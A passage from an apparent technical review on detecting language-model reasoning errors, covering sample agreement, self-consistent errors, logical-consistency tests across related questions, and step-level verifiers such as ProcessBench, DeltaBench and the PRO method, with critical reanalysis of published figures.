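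Open-ended mathematics doesn't have this problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems with numerical answers, Althoubi measured AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 for agreement among samples from the Qwen3 models. Agreement is a strong detector on MATH-500 but a mediocre one on GPQA, so results on one kind of test are a poor guide to results on the other.

### Errors that repeat on every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the errors that repeated sampling can expose from those it can't. They started with the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token. For every wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent if even one sample differed in meaning. They then built a test set for each kind of error, with the same number of errors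 and the same number of right answers in both sets.

These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.83 |
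| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did no better elsewhere, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors across four models and two datasets. These low scores follow almost directly from the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if its samples agree, so its entropy should be at or near zero, and no right answer can score below zero. If every such error scores exactly zero, the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also score zero, so it cannot exceed 0.5.

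The probes are more informative because they don't use agreement. They too did worse on self-consistent errors, but they stayed well above chance, so the hidden states contain some evidence of an error even when every sample repeats it.

Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The second model only reads the answer once and generates nothing. Adding it raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87, or from 0.73 to 0.83 when the training data came from another dataset.

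Part of the benefit probably comes from using a bigger model. On answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825 and a probe on Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.869. The best weighting of the two gave the smaller model's probe zero weight. But size doesn't explain all of the benefit, because adding Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family, raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but repeated sampling could expose a smaller share of them. The study used short factual questions, so the finding may not carry over to multi-step reasoning.

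### How reasoning changes the wrong answers

Models trained to reason differ from other models in many ways, which makes it hard to tell how reasoning itself affects errors. To address this, Althoubi used Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Althoubi tested the 8 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen3 along with four other models, taking eight samples for each of 1,171 problems, for a total of 74,944 samples.

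For each problem, Althoubi computed a *collision index*, the probability that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. Suppose two of eight samples on the pens problem are right, four give 28 and two give 17. Then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or about 0.47. If all six wrong samples gave 28, C would be 1, and if they all differed, C would be 0. The index C estimates c in the agreement formula.

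The smaller model's results show two changes when reasoning is on:

| Benchmark | Collision index, off → on | Problems with under half of samples right, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 79.8% → 17.0% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 30.5% → 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 21.4% → 15.0% |

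The collision index rose in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks at each of two model sizes), with a median rise of 0.13. This could happen because reasoning solves the easier problems and leaves those with one tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that still had enough problems.

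Only three of the nine confidence intervals in that stricter test exclude zero, so most of the differences are too noisy to be convincing individually. The argument depends on all of them pointing the same way, in two models from one family. Althoubi also reports that the smaller model gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. This is weaker evidence, because only about 4% of its samples were wrong with reasoning on, compared with 16% with it off, and fewer mistakes would produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

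Voting lost little overall, although it should suffer when wrong answers coincide more, because reasoning left far fewer problems where the way errors cluster could change the result. When five of eight samples are right, the right answer wins however the other three fall. When only three are right, it wins if the five wrong samples split 2–2–1 and loses if they split 4–1. Clustering therefore matters mainly on problems where fewer than half the samples are right. Errors did more damage on those problems, but reasoning cut their share from 36.9% to 13.6% on average (the table's last column).

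Going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the other benchmarks, it removed 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for non-reasoning models. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote was correct 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models. This difference is in the direction expected if clustered errors hurt voting, but it could be chance (p = 0.10).

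Agreement became a slightly worse detector when reasoning was turned on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one. Voting is still useful for choosing the best answer from a reasoning model, but relying on disagreement as a warning is likely to miss somewhat more errors.

Althoubi attributes the failure of agreement in Bahuguna's study to this concentration of errors, but that can't be the full reason, since neither of Bahuguna's models has a reasoning mode. Wrong answers can evidently cluster without one, and on GPQA the Qwen3 index was already above 0.6 with reasoning off.

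### Giving confident samples more weight

Althoubi tested whether samples that show more signs of confidence should get a bigger vote, using seven weighting methods on eight model configurations and five benchmarks. The weights were based on signals such as token probabilities, the length of the trace, hedging words and a trained probe. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Wang, Wei and colleagues got a similar result in 2022, when they weighted PaLM's votes by average token probability and scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain majority vote.

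Althoubi fitted a model that predicts correctness from six signals, including the log-probability of the answer's tokens. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With the other five signals held fixed, higher confidence was therefore associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on. For the larger model, the weight was negative in both modes (−0.080 and −0.379). These are single fits without error bars, and a weight can change sign because the signals overlap, so the results don't establish that confidence generally predicts error in reasoning models. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a signal tested in one mode works in the other.

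Bahuguna found a likely reason why confidence measured at the answer is so little help. For Qwen2.5-7B, he compared the log-probability of the letter the model chose with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the median margin was at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one. The reasoning trace apparently determines the answer before the model writes it, so dissenting samples look as certain as the rest.

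When Bahuguna pooled all the questions, the margin exceeded 10 in 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones. But the difference disappeared when he compared right and wrong samples of the same question. The margin could help a little in deciding which questions to doubt, but gave no detectable help in choosing between conflicting answers to the same question.

### Stronger models in finance

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are much more capable than most of the models above, on professional finance exams and calculations from financial tables. The models answered each question in its original form and in three variants, which might reorder the options, rephrase the question or translate it. The consistency score therefore mostly measures agreement across versions of a question rather than across repeated samples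 of one version. One of the ten kinds of variant repeated the question with different reasoning prompts, and it produced consistent errors at about the same rate as the whole study, roughly 5% of observations.

With a cut-off of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 23,170 observations divide as follows:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 |

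The high-consistency group contained 90% of all observations and 60% of the 2,014 wrong answers. Keeping only that group would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, a cut of about a third. As a detector of wrong answers, low consistency had a recall of 40% and a precision of 34%, which makes it useful for choosing which answers to check first but not for certifying that the rest are correct.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova go further and argue that these errors reflect fixed wrong preferences, partly because the number of errors hardly changes as the cut-off rises from 0.6 to 1. Much of that stability comes from the scoring. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, their entropy-based score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.59 or 1, so any cut-off from 0.6 to 1 requires all four to agree. They also report that 77.7% of the high-consistency errors (942) were identical across all variants.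 The three multiple-choice datasets produced exactly 942 of the high-consistency errors, so this figure too probably reflects the question format. Four answers are also a small sample, and further sampling might have produced some disagreement.

### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

One way to catch an error that a model always repeats is to ask another model. The evidence on how well this works seems to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But Zhang, Gondara and Novikova report that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 3.5 times as many errors as would be expected if their errors were independent.

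These are different quantities, and both figures could be correct for the same pair of models. If Llama made self-consistent errors on 3% of all questions and the two models' errors were independent, the overlap would be at most 3%, and 9.6% would be more than three times that.

The ratio of 3.5 also compares unlike things. It divides the 159 *consistent* errors the models shared by the 45 shared errors *of any kind* expected among 4,264 items if the models erred independently. The models shared 282 errors of any kind, so the like-for-like ratio is 6.3. If the two models were wrong equally often, 45 expected shared errors would imply about 440 errors each, nearly two thirds of them shared. This is far more overlap than 9.6%, even allowing for Tan and colleagues' stricter count, which required the same wrong answer every time.

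Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Tan and colleagues used short factual questions with open answers, and models trained on different data may lack different facts. Exam questions come with wrong options designed to look right, and a mistake in the answer key counts as an error for both models. Questions that are hard for every model also raise the overlap above what independence would predict. Because each finance question appears in up to ten sets of variants, one hard question can count as several shared errors.

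Ding ran a small test that avoids some of these problems by considering only questions that two models both got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 such questions (67%), compared with the 31% expected from the models' general preferences for certain letters. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 (71%, against an expected 38%) and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50%, against an expected 27%), though the last difference could be chance. Models from different companies seem to share specific wrong answers, but a few dozen cases can't show how often.

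By the estimate above, about a third of each model's errors were not shared, and comparing answers would expose many of those. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's conclusion that comparing models does not detect errors of this kind is therefore too strong. But a match between two models is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if they erred independently. Tan and colleagues' method reads hidden states, so it doesn't depend on the second model giving a different answer, but it needs marked examples for training. For either method, a small set of questions from the same field with known answers would show how much a given pair of models' errors overlap.

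### A doubtful problem, not a faulty step

Even when disagreement correctly signals an error, it doesn't show where the error is. The vote and the semantic entropy depend only on the final answers, and in the pens problem several different mistakes lead to 28. These measures can at most identify a problem whose traces deserve a closer look.

Farquhar and colleagues faced the same difficulty with longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and wanted to find the false statements. Resampling each sentence didn't work well, because a new sentence might be about the person's family when the old one was about their job. So they split the biographies into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. They then scored each claim by averaging the semantic entropy over its questions, which detected false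 claims better than asking the model directly whether they were true. The measure still only marked questions as doubtful, but each question now concerned a single claim.

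## Tests of consistency across related questions

Repeated sampling compares a model's answers to the same question, but researchers can also compare its answers to different questions whose answers constrain each other. If a model says that 91 is prime and also that 91 is divisible by 7, at least one answer is wrong, even if it gives both answers on every sample. These tests can therefore catch some errors that repeated sampling misses because the model makes them on every sample.

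### Answers that cannot all be true

The tests rely on a few logical relations:

| Relation | Answers that clash |
|---|---|
| Negation | "91 is prime" is true; "91 is not prime" is true |
| Symmetry | Ann is Bo's cousin; Bo is not Ann's cousin |
| Transitivity | A is left of B; B is left of C; C is left of A |
| Implication | The system is chaotic; the system is not deterministic |
| Judging one's own output | The model writes an example of a fallacy, then denies that the text is an example of it |

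(Negation pairs also serve to train some probes.)

In the transitivity example, no arrangement of three points on a line fits all three answers. Checking the six possible orders shows that one or two answers are wrong, but any of the three could be wrong.

More questions can narrow this down. Suppose we add a fourth point, D, and the model says that A is left of D, B is left of D, and D is left of C. This creates another contradiction, because A is left of D, D is left of C, and C is left of A. Both contradictions involve "C is left of A". Reversing that one answer makes all six answers fit the order A, B, D, C, while any other repair must change at least two answers.

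The smallest repair is a good guess if errors are rare and independent, but a single false belief can produce several wrong answers. Suppose the true order is B, D, C, A, and the model mistakenly places A near the left end. It answers that A is left of B and left of D, which is wrong, and that C is left of A, which is right. The smallest repair reverses the right answer, because that removes the contradiction with only one change. If the model got every comparison backwards, its answers would give the reverse of the true order without any contradiction.

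### Repairing a set of answers

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, applied this idea to larger sets. They asked twelve models which of two artworks came out first, which of two historical figures was born first, and where US cities and states lie relative to each other. They treated each answer as an arrow from one object to another, so a contradiction appears as a cycle of arrows. For N objects,

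inconsistency = arrows that go against the best order / (N(N − 1)/2)

The researchers asked about every pair in both directions, so 20 artworks give 190 pairs and 380 answers. GPT-4o's score of 4.2% on artworks means 8 of its 380 answers went against the order. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so they approximated it, which can overstate the inconsistency but not understate it.

| Inconsistency (%) | Artworks | Ancient figures | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south |
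|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 82.2 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 83.9 | 17.9 |

These models are now old, but their errors are still informative. The two small models did far worse on east–west comparisons than on north–south ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to negative longitudes, since many models make mistakes when comparing numbers such as −82° and −91°. The models must have made this mistake only some of the time, because a model that always reversed the order would have been consistent. Other contradictions arose when a model gave different dates on different occasions, was biased toward the word "before", or discussed the two objects in swapped order without swapping the answer back.

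Lin and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the answers. The graph-based repair finds groups of objects connected by cycles, ranks the objects in each group by how many arrows point to them, and reverses the arrows that go against the ranking. The energy-based repair gives every object a position x on a line and charges a penalty for each answer "i comes before j":

penalty = max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ)

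The penalty is zero when j is at least one unit after i. The software then moves the objects to minimize the total penalty. For the bare cycle of A, B and C, the lowest total is 3, and all six orders can reach it, so this method doesn't identify which answer is wrong either. With D included, placing A, B, D and C at 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the lowest total, 4, all of which comes from "C is left of A".

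Both repairs always produce a consistent order, but whether that order is correct depends on the original answers. GPT-4o's repaired map of the US states resembled the real map, while Qwen2-7B's was close to random. Lin and colleagues also took the true relations between states, reversed some at random and applied the energy-based repair. It recovered almost all of the true order when they reversed few relations, and its error rate rose steadily as they reversed more. Random reversals are an easy case, since real mistakes, such as those about negative longitudes, tend to come in groups.

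For the east–west order of 51 states, which involves 1,275 pairs, adding just 14 true comparisons from outside the model to GPT-4o's answers was enough to correct the whole order. The procedure used the true order to find the most misplaced state and choose a fact about it, so someone without that order would probably need more facts.

Teaching small models the facts did not make them consistent. After training on the states' coordinates, Llama-3-8B recalled them with 96% accuracy, up from 27%, but its inconsistency on comparisons between states hardly changed. Qwen2-7B also learned many of the coordinates, and its inconsistency rose by 13 points. The models' inconsistency therefore came at least partly from how they compared the facts.

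### Rules about chaotic systems

Thomas (2026), in *ChaosBench-Logic*, tested implications instead of orderings. The benchmark has 621 yes-or-no questions about 30 dynamical systems, such as equations for weather or chemical reactions, and 11 properties that each system may have. Thirteen axioms connect the properties:

- A chaotic system is deterministic, is not random, has a positive Lyapunov exponent (nearby starting points separate exponentially fast), is sensitive to initial conditions, is unpredictable in detail and is predictable statistically.
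- A system with a positive Lyapunov exponent is sensitive and unpredictable in detail.
- A system with a strange attractor is chaotic.
- A system that is periodic, is quasi-periodic or settles to a fixed point is not chaotic.
- A random system is not deterministic.

The axioms hold in only one direction. A chaotic system is sensitive to initial conditions, but a sensitive system need not be chaotic, and Thomas reports that models often wrongly infer the converse of such rules. A model that calls the same system both chaotic and random violates an axiom. If that axiom is sound, at least one of those answers is wrong, whatever the system's true properties. The strange attractor axiom is unsound because some strange attractors aren't chaotic, so a violation of it may reflect an error in the axiom rather than in the model's answers.

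Each dialogue in Thomas has three to six questions about one system. Thomas defines a count of contradictions and broken axioms within each dialogue but publishes no totals. The published results are accuracies, which are not coherence measures because they require the right answers. A model gets credit for a dialogue only if it answers every question correctly.

| Model | Single questions right (%) | Whole dialogues right (%) |
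|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4, written reasoning | 88.2 | 53.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.6 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 91.6 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3 70B, written reasoning | 89.5 | 65.3 |

Thomas takes the gap between accuracy per question and accuracy per dialogue as a sign that models fail to keep a stable picture of a system, but a gap of this size would appear even if errors were random. Thomas also points out that a model with 92% accuracy per question would get three independent questions all right 78% of the time and six all right 61% of the time. Thomas adds that real errors cluster within dialogues, but this can't explain the low dialogue scores. Clustering would raise them, because the same number of errors would affect fewer dialogues.

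Written reasoning lowered both single-question and dialogue accuracy for the two models that Thomas tested with it. GPT-4's loss of 5.8 points on single questions is too large to be chance, but Llama-3's loss of 2.1 points could be due to chance. The dialogue percentages fit a total of 49 dialogues, which would mean GPT-4 got eight fewer right and Llama-3 got five fewer. GPT-4's drop in dialogue accuracy is about what its extra errors on single questions would produce, so it is not separate evidence that reasoning makes a model contradict itself. Neither model had the training that current reasoning models get.

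All the models scored 0% on the hardest category, which combines several rules in one question. Guessing should get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so this category may contain very few questions or have errors in its answer key.

In *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (2026), Thomas expanded the benchmark to 40,886 questions with 78 links between properties and tested a repair algorithm. For each system, the algorithm changed the fewest model answers needed to satisfy every rule. Thomas scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance. On questions about single properties, the repair raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.22 to 0.33 and Mistral-7B from 0.17 to 0.28, while the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed. The repaired answers contained no contradictions, but Llama's were still far from right. When Thomas used them to answer questions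 that chain several rules together, Llama's score fell by 0.20.

### A model judging its own output

Many automated systems have a model check its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how well such checks agree with the task the model had just carried out. They ran twelve tests on ten models, with 3,951 instances covering 491 concepts. In one test, the model writes an example of a concept and then, given a new prompt, judges whether the example is valid. In another, it gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then judges whether the reasoning is incomplete. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.89 for valid examples but −0.08 for incomplete reasoning.

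They then compared consistency with medical mistakes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025), in which language models played doctor and patient. In one conversation, the "doctor" proposed certain antidepressants to a patient taking ibuprofen and said there were no major interactions, although the combination can cause bleeding. Proniakin and colleagues turned such mistakes into short patient stories, and physicians confirmed 215 of them. A language model judged whether each tested model repeated the mistake.

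Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher self-consistency repeated more of the mistakes, even after they adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions (coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036). They call this a consistency dilemma because consistency is useful in automated systems, but the more consistent models are also more prone to mistakes.

The design gives this reading only weak support. The link holds between models, but when Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). Their 440 combinations of model and concept cover 49 concepts, which implies about nine models. The finding therefore rests on roughly nine data points, too few for reliable significance tests, and the models also differ in age, size and training.

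The coefficient also depends heavily on the incomplete-reasoning test, without which it drops to 0.617 and is no longer significant (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest that the test resembles a common medical failure, in which a model gives broadly correct guidance but leaves out urgent warnings. But a model scores as consistent on this test when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. That ability should make it less likely to overlook a missing warning, so their explanation predicts the opposite of the observed relationship.

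Another problem with the scoring is that a model that tends to say "yes" will look consistent, because "yes" is the consistent verdict in ten of the twelve tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. A model can also be scored as inconsistent for a correct verdict, which happens when it fails to make its reasoning incomplete and then rightly says that nothing is missing.

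The choice of mistakes could also affect the ranking. Proniakin and colleagues kept a mistake only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated it, and if neither did, they tried a harder version of the story. Models that resemble those two may therefore look worse than they would on a random set of mistakes. At least one model, Mistral Large, doesn't fit the pattern. It was less consistent than average on five of the six tests about examples and properties, yet it avoided only 13% of the mistakes, the lowest share of any model.

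We can still reasonably conclude that a high consistency score is not evidence that a model is safe to use. The result within models is more relevant to localisation, because low consistency on a concept did not predict medical mistakes involving that concept. Noise could partly explain this, because the spread of the scores suggests that each concept got only one trial per test, or twelve yes-or-no outcomes in all.

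### Dividing claims into two camps

The repairs above need a known rule, such as that "left of" is transitive. *Coherence-driven inference* works with any claims that a model can compare. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, had language models build a graph in which each claim is a point. (This is Jewell Thomas, not the Noel Thomas behind ChaosBench-Logic.) A link between two claims has a positive weight if they fit together and a negative weight if they conflict. An algorithm then divides the claims into two groups, one to accept and one to reject, so as to maximise

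coherence = −(sum of the weights of links between the groups)

Coherence is higher for divisions that separate conflicting claims and keep compatible ones together. For example, the pens problem might produce three claims: (a) the boxes hold 98 pens, (b) 83 pens are left after giving away 15, and (c) the boxes hold 96 pens. Claims a and b are compatible, so that pair has weight +1. Each of them conflicts with c, so those two pairs have weight −1. Putting a and b in one group and c in the other gives a coherence of 2, and every other division gives 0.

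The algorithm divides the claims correctly, but the formula gives the same score whichever group is accepted. Accepting the larger group would keep the error. A calculator shows that c is correct, so the method rejects both a and b. Yet b follows correctly from a, so even with outside help the method identifies the group of claims affected by the error but not the step that caused it.

Huntsman and Thomas tested whether models can build the graphs, using 76 artificial ones with 5 to 23 claims each. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.90 when few claims were related and 0.69 when most were. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, scored 0.92 and 0.62. The algorithm can find the exact best division of a graph at these sizes, but if the model gets the links wrong, that division may not be the best one for the claims themselves.

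Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, applied the method to six claims about ending the war in Ukraine, drawn from a White House meeting. The best of the 32 ways to split the claims into two sides put three on each side. Huntsman chose which side to accept using one claim he considered an objective fact: that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and has repeatedly broken agreements. Accepting that side also meant accepting that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless, a judgement that needs its own argument.

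Links between pairs of claims also can't capture some contradictions. "A is left of B", "B is left of C" and "C is left of A" can't all be true, but any two of them are compatible, so a graph of pairwise conflicts doesn't show the contradiction. Huntsman and Thomas acknowledge this limitation and propose a more general version that can relate three or more claims at once.

### From a faulty rule to a faulty step

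A pattern of contradictions between answers to separate prompts points to something the prompts share, such as a relation like "east of", a rule that the model reads in reverse, or a concept that it applies inconsistently. The pattern seldom identifies a faulty step in a reasoning trace, because each answer may come from its own trace, and a contradiction between two answers does not show where either trace went wrong.

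Testing a particular step requires a question about that step. In the pens problem, asking how many pens the 12 boxes hold tests step 1 directly. Asking how many pens each class gets might show that the final answer is wrong, but the error could still be in any of the four steps.

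## Checking the steps of one trace against each other

Testing a step by asking a question about it requires someone to know which question to ask. Other methods need only the text. They compare each step of a trace with the problem, the surrounding steps or other traces of the same problem, and many of them identify a faulty step. To check whether they identify the right one, researchers need traces in which people have already marked the error.

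### How people mark the faulty step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to mathematics problems ranging from school to olympiad level. Because models divide their solutions into paragraphs differently, the researchers had another language model move the paragraph breaks so that each paragraph contained one complete step. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. The researchers gave them reference solutions because annotators who were unsure how to solve a problem had hesitated over their labels.

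Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same label, and the team discarded the solution if no three ever did. They lost about 30% of the solutions this way. Even among the rest, the first three annotators often disagreed about where a faulty solution went wrong:

| Problems | First three agreed (faulty solutions) | First three agreed (sound solutions) | Right answers with a faulty step |
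|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school sums) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions, including the discarded ones. A checker's answer that differs from the official label may therefore match the judgement of a mathematician who disagreed with that label. The benchmark is also easier than real traces because it excludes the most disputed solutions.

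The last column shows how much a check of final answers would miss. On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions with a right answer contained a faulty step. The annotators also counted missing justifications as errors, so some of these steps are incomplete rather than false.

Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error because it is unclear which steps count as correct after it. In the pens trace, 98 − 15 = 83 is a correct subtraction that gives the wrong number of pens, so two careful readers could label it differently.

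Marking only the first error works less well for long traces in which a model makes a mistake, notices it and starts again. For these, *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which has 1,236 traces averaging 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 grouped the steps of each trace into sections, one for each subtask, and annotators marked every faulty section and the first wrong step in it. Traces average 16 sections, so finding a faulty section still leaves almost 300 tokens to search.

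### Where scores stand

On ProcessBench, a checker must either name the earliest faulty step or declare the solution sound. Let a be the share of faulty solutions for which it names exactly the labelled step, and b the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that accepts everything has b = 1 and a = 0, so it scores zero. When Zheng and colleagues simply asked each model to find the earliest error in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9% and GPT-4o averaged 61.9%.

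They also tested process reward models, which are trained to score each step. Math-Shepherd, which learned from labels based on how often continuations from a step reached the right answer, averaged only 31.5%. A model that learned from human step labels averaged 56.5%, although it also started from a model specialised in mathematics. Labels based on continuations measure whether a trace can still reach the right answer, which is possible even after an invalid step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step labels, was the strongest overall, and a scorer trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very badly.

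Long traces are harder to check. On DeltaBench, the best model He and colleagues tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8%. (This is the ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench scores.) More recently, Zhang and colleagues tested five open-weight models as auditors on 130 long traces in which GPT-5.4 had planted errors. Overall F1 ranged from 66.3% for Qwen3-32B to 82.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but much of that came from spotting unsafe content and redundant reasoning. On logical errors, F1 was only 34.6% to 60.3%. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported a logical error, it was right 80% of the time, but it found only 48% of the logical errors in the traces. The strongest closed models, which were not tested, would probably do better.

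### Tracing an alarm back to its source

Wang and colleagues' theorems show that checking each step against the next can raise an earlier alarm, but not that the alarm will fall on the faulty step. Their method, PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin), therefore treats the alarm as the start of a search. It needs no training, because a language model does all the work in response to different prompts:

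1. It checks whether the problem and the earlier steps support the current step.
2. It checks whether the current step is a sound basis for the next one.
3. If the step passes the forward check but fails the check against the next step, the model examines the link between the two steps more finely.
4. PRO raises an alarm at the first step that these checks reject. If they reject none, it reports that the trace has no error and stops.
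5. After an alarm, the model lists up to five suspects from anywhere in the trace, always including the step with the alarm. It rewrites each suspect using only the problem and the steps before it, then checks the rewritten step.
6. The model picks one suspect as the source, considering the order of the steps, the position of the alarm, the whole trace and the results of the rewriting.

In the pens trace (12 × 8 = 98, then 83 pens left, then 27.67 per class, then 28), a checker that requires whole numbers of pens but doesn't redo the multiplication first flags the link from step 2 to step 3. Checking each operation separately shows that the subtraction is correct but the division leaves a fraction. The check still fails, and the checker flags step 2.

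The search for suspect steps can now include step 1. Rewriting step 2 gives 98 − 15 = 83 again, so it doesn't help. Rewriting step 1 makes the model recompute 12 × 8, which exposes the error if it writes 96 this time. This stage is in effect repeated sampling of a single step, and it fails if the model writes 98 again.

The check on the rewritten step could also mislead. Wang and colleagues define it with the same two tests as before, and the old step 2 still starts from 98. A strict checker would mark the correct repair as a failure because 96 doesn't match 98. PRO can still choose step 1, since the result of the rewriting is only one input to the model's final choice.

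The search adds considerably to the number of prompts. For a trace with n steps, one prompt can check the whole text, and a forward check takes n prompts. PRO takes 2n − 1 if it finds nothing wrong, which is seven for the pens example. After an alarm, it can take another 17: one to list the suspects, five to rewrite them, ten to check the results and one to choose.

### What the search gains

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV (Graph of Verification), a method that checks only forwards. They used the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench and 450 medical traces, half of which contained a planted error. In each cell, the first figure is for GoV and the second for PRO:

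| Model doing the checking | GSM8K: first errors located (%) | GSM8K: sound traces accepted (%) | Medical: first errors located (%) | Medical: sound traces accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1, 68.1 | 94.8, 94.3 | 27.6, 40.0 | 81.8, 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0, 76.8 | 97.4, 90.7 | 28.9, 38.2 | 80.4, 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7, 80.7 | 95.3, 95.3 | 33.8, 42.2 | 59.1, 48.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6, 70.5 | 93.3, 92.8 | 12.4, 27.1 | 88.4, 86.7 |

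On GSM8K, PRO's gain over GoV is small. Across the four models, PRO located 18 more first errors but also rejected 15 more sound solutions. GoV had a slightly higher F1 with Qwen2.5-32B, while PRO's F1 was higher by about one point or less with the other models.

Simpler checks also did well on the same solutions. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, o1-mini scored 93.2% with a single prompt, compared with 87.4% for PRO's best result. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.9% by majority vote over eight readings of each solution, compared with 80.1% as part of PRO. For the two Qwen models, voting still scored lower than PRO, so PRO can help, but someone with access to a stronger model would gain more by using that model.

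The medical results favour PRO more clearly. It located 101 more planted errors than GoV, but also rejected 69 more traces labelled sound. Some of those rejections may be justified, because Wang and colleagues labelled every unmodified trace as sound. In one example, a trace about a boy with type 1 diabetes makes an unsupported causal claim in step 2. Steps 3 and 4 are plausible, but step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV located the error at step 5, while PRO located it at step 2.

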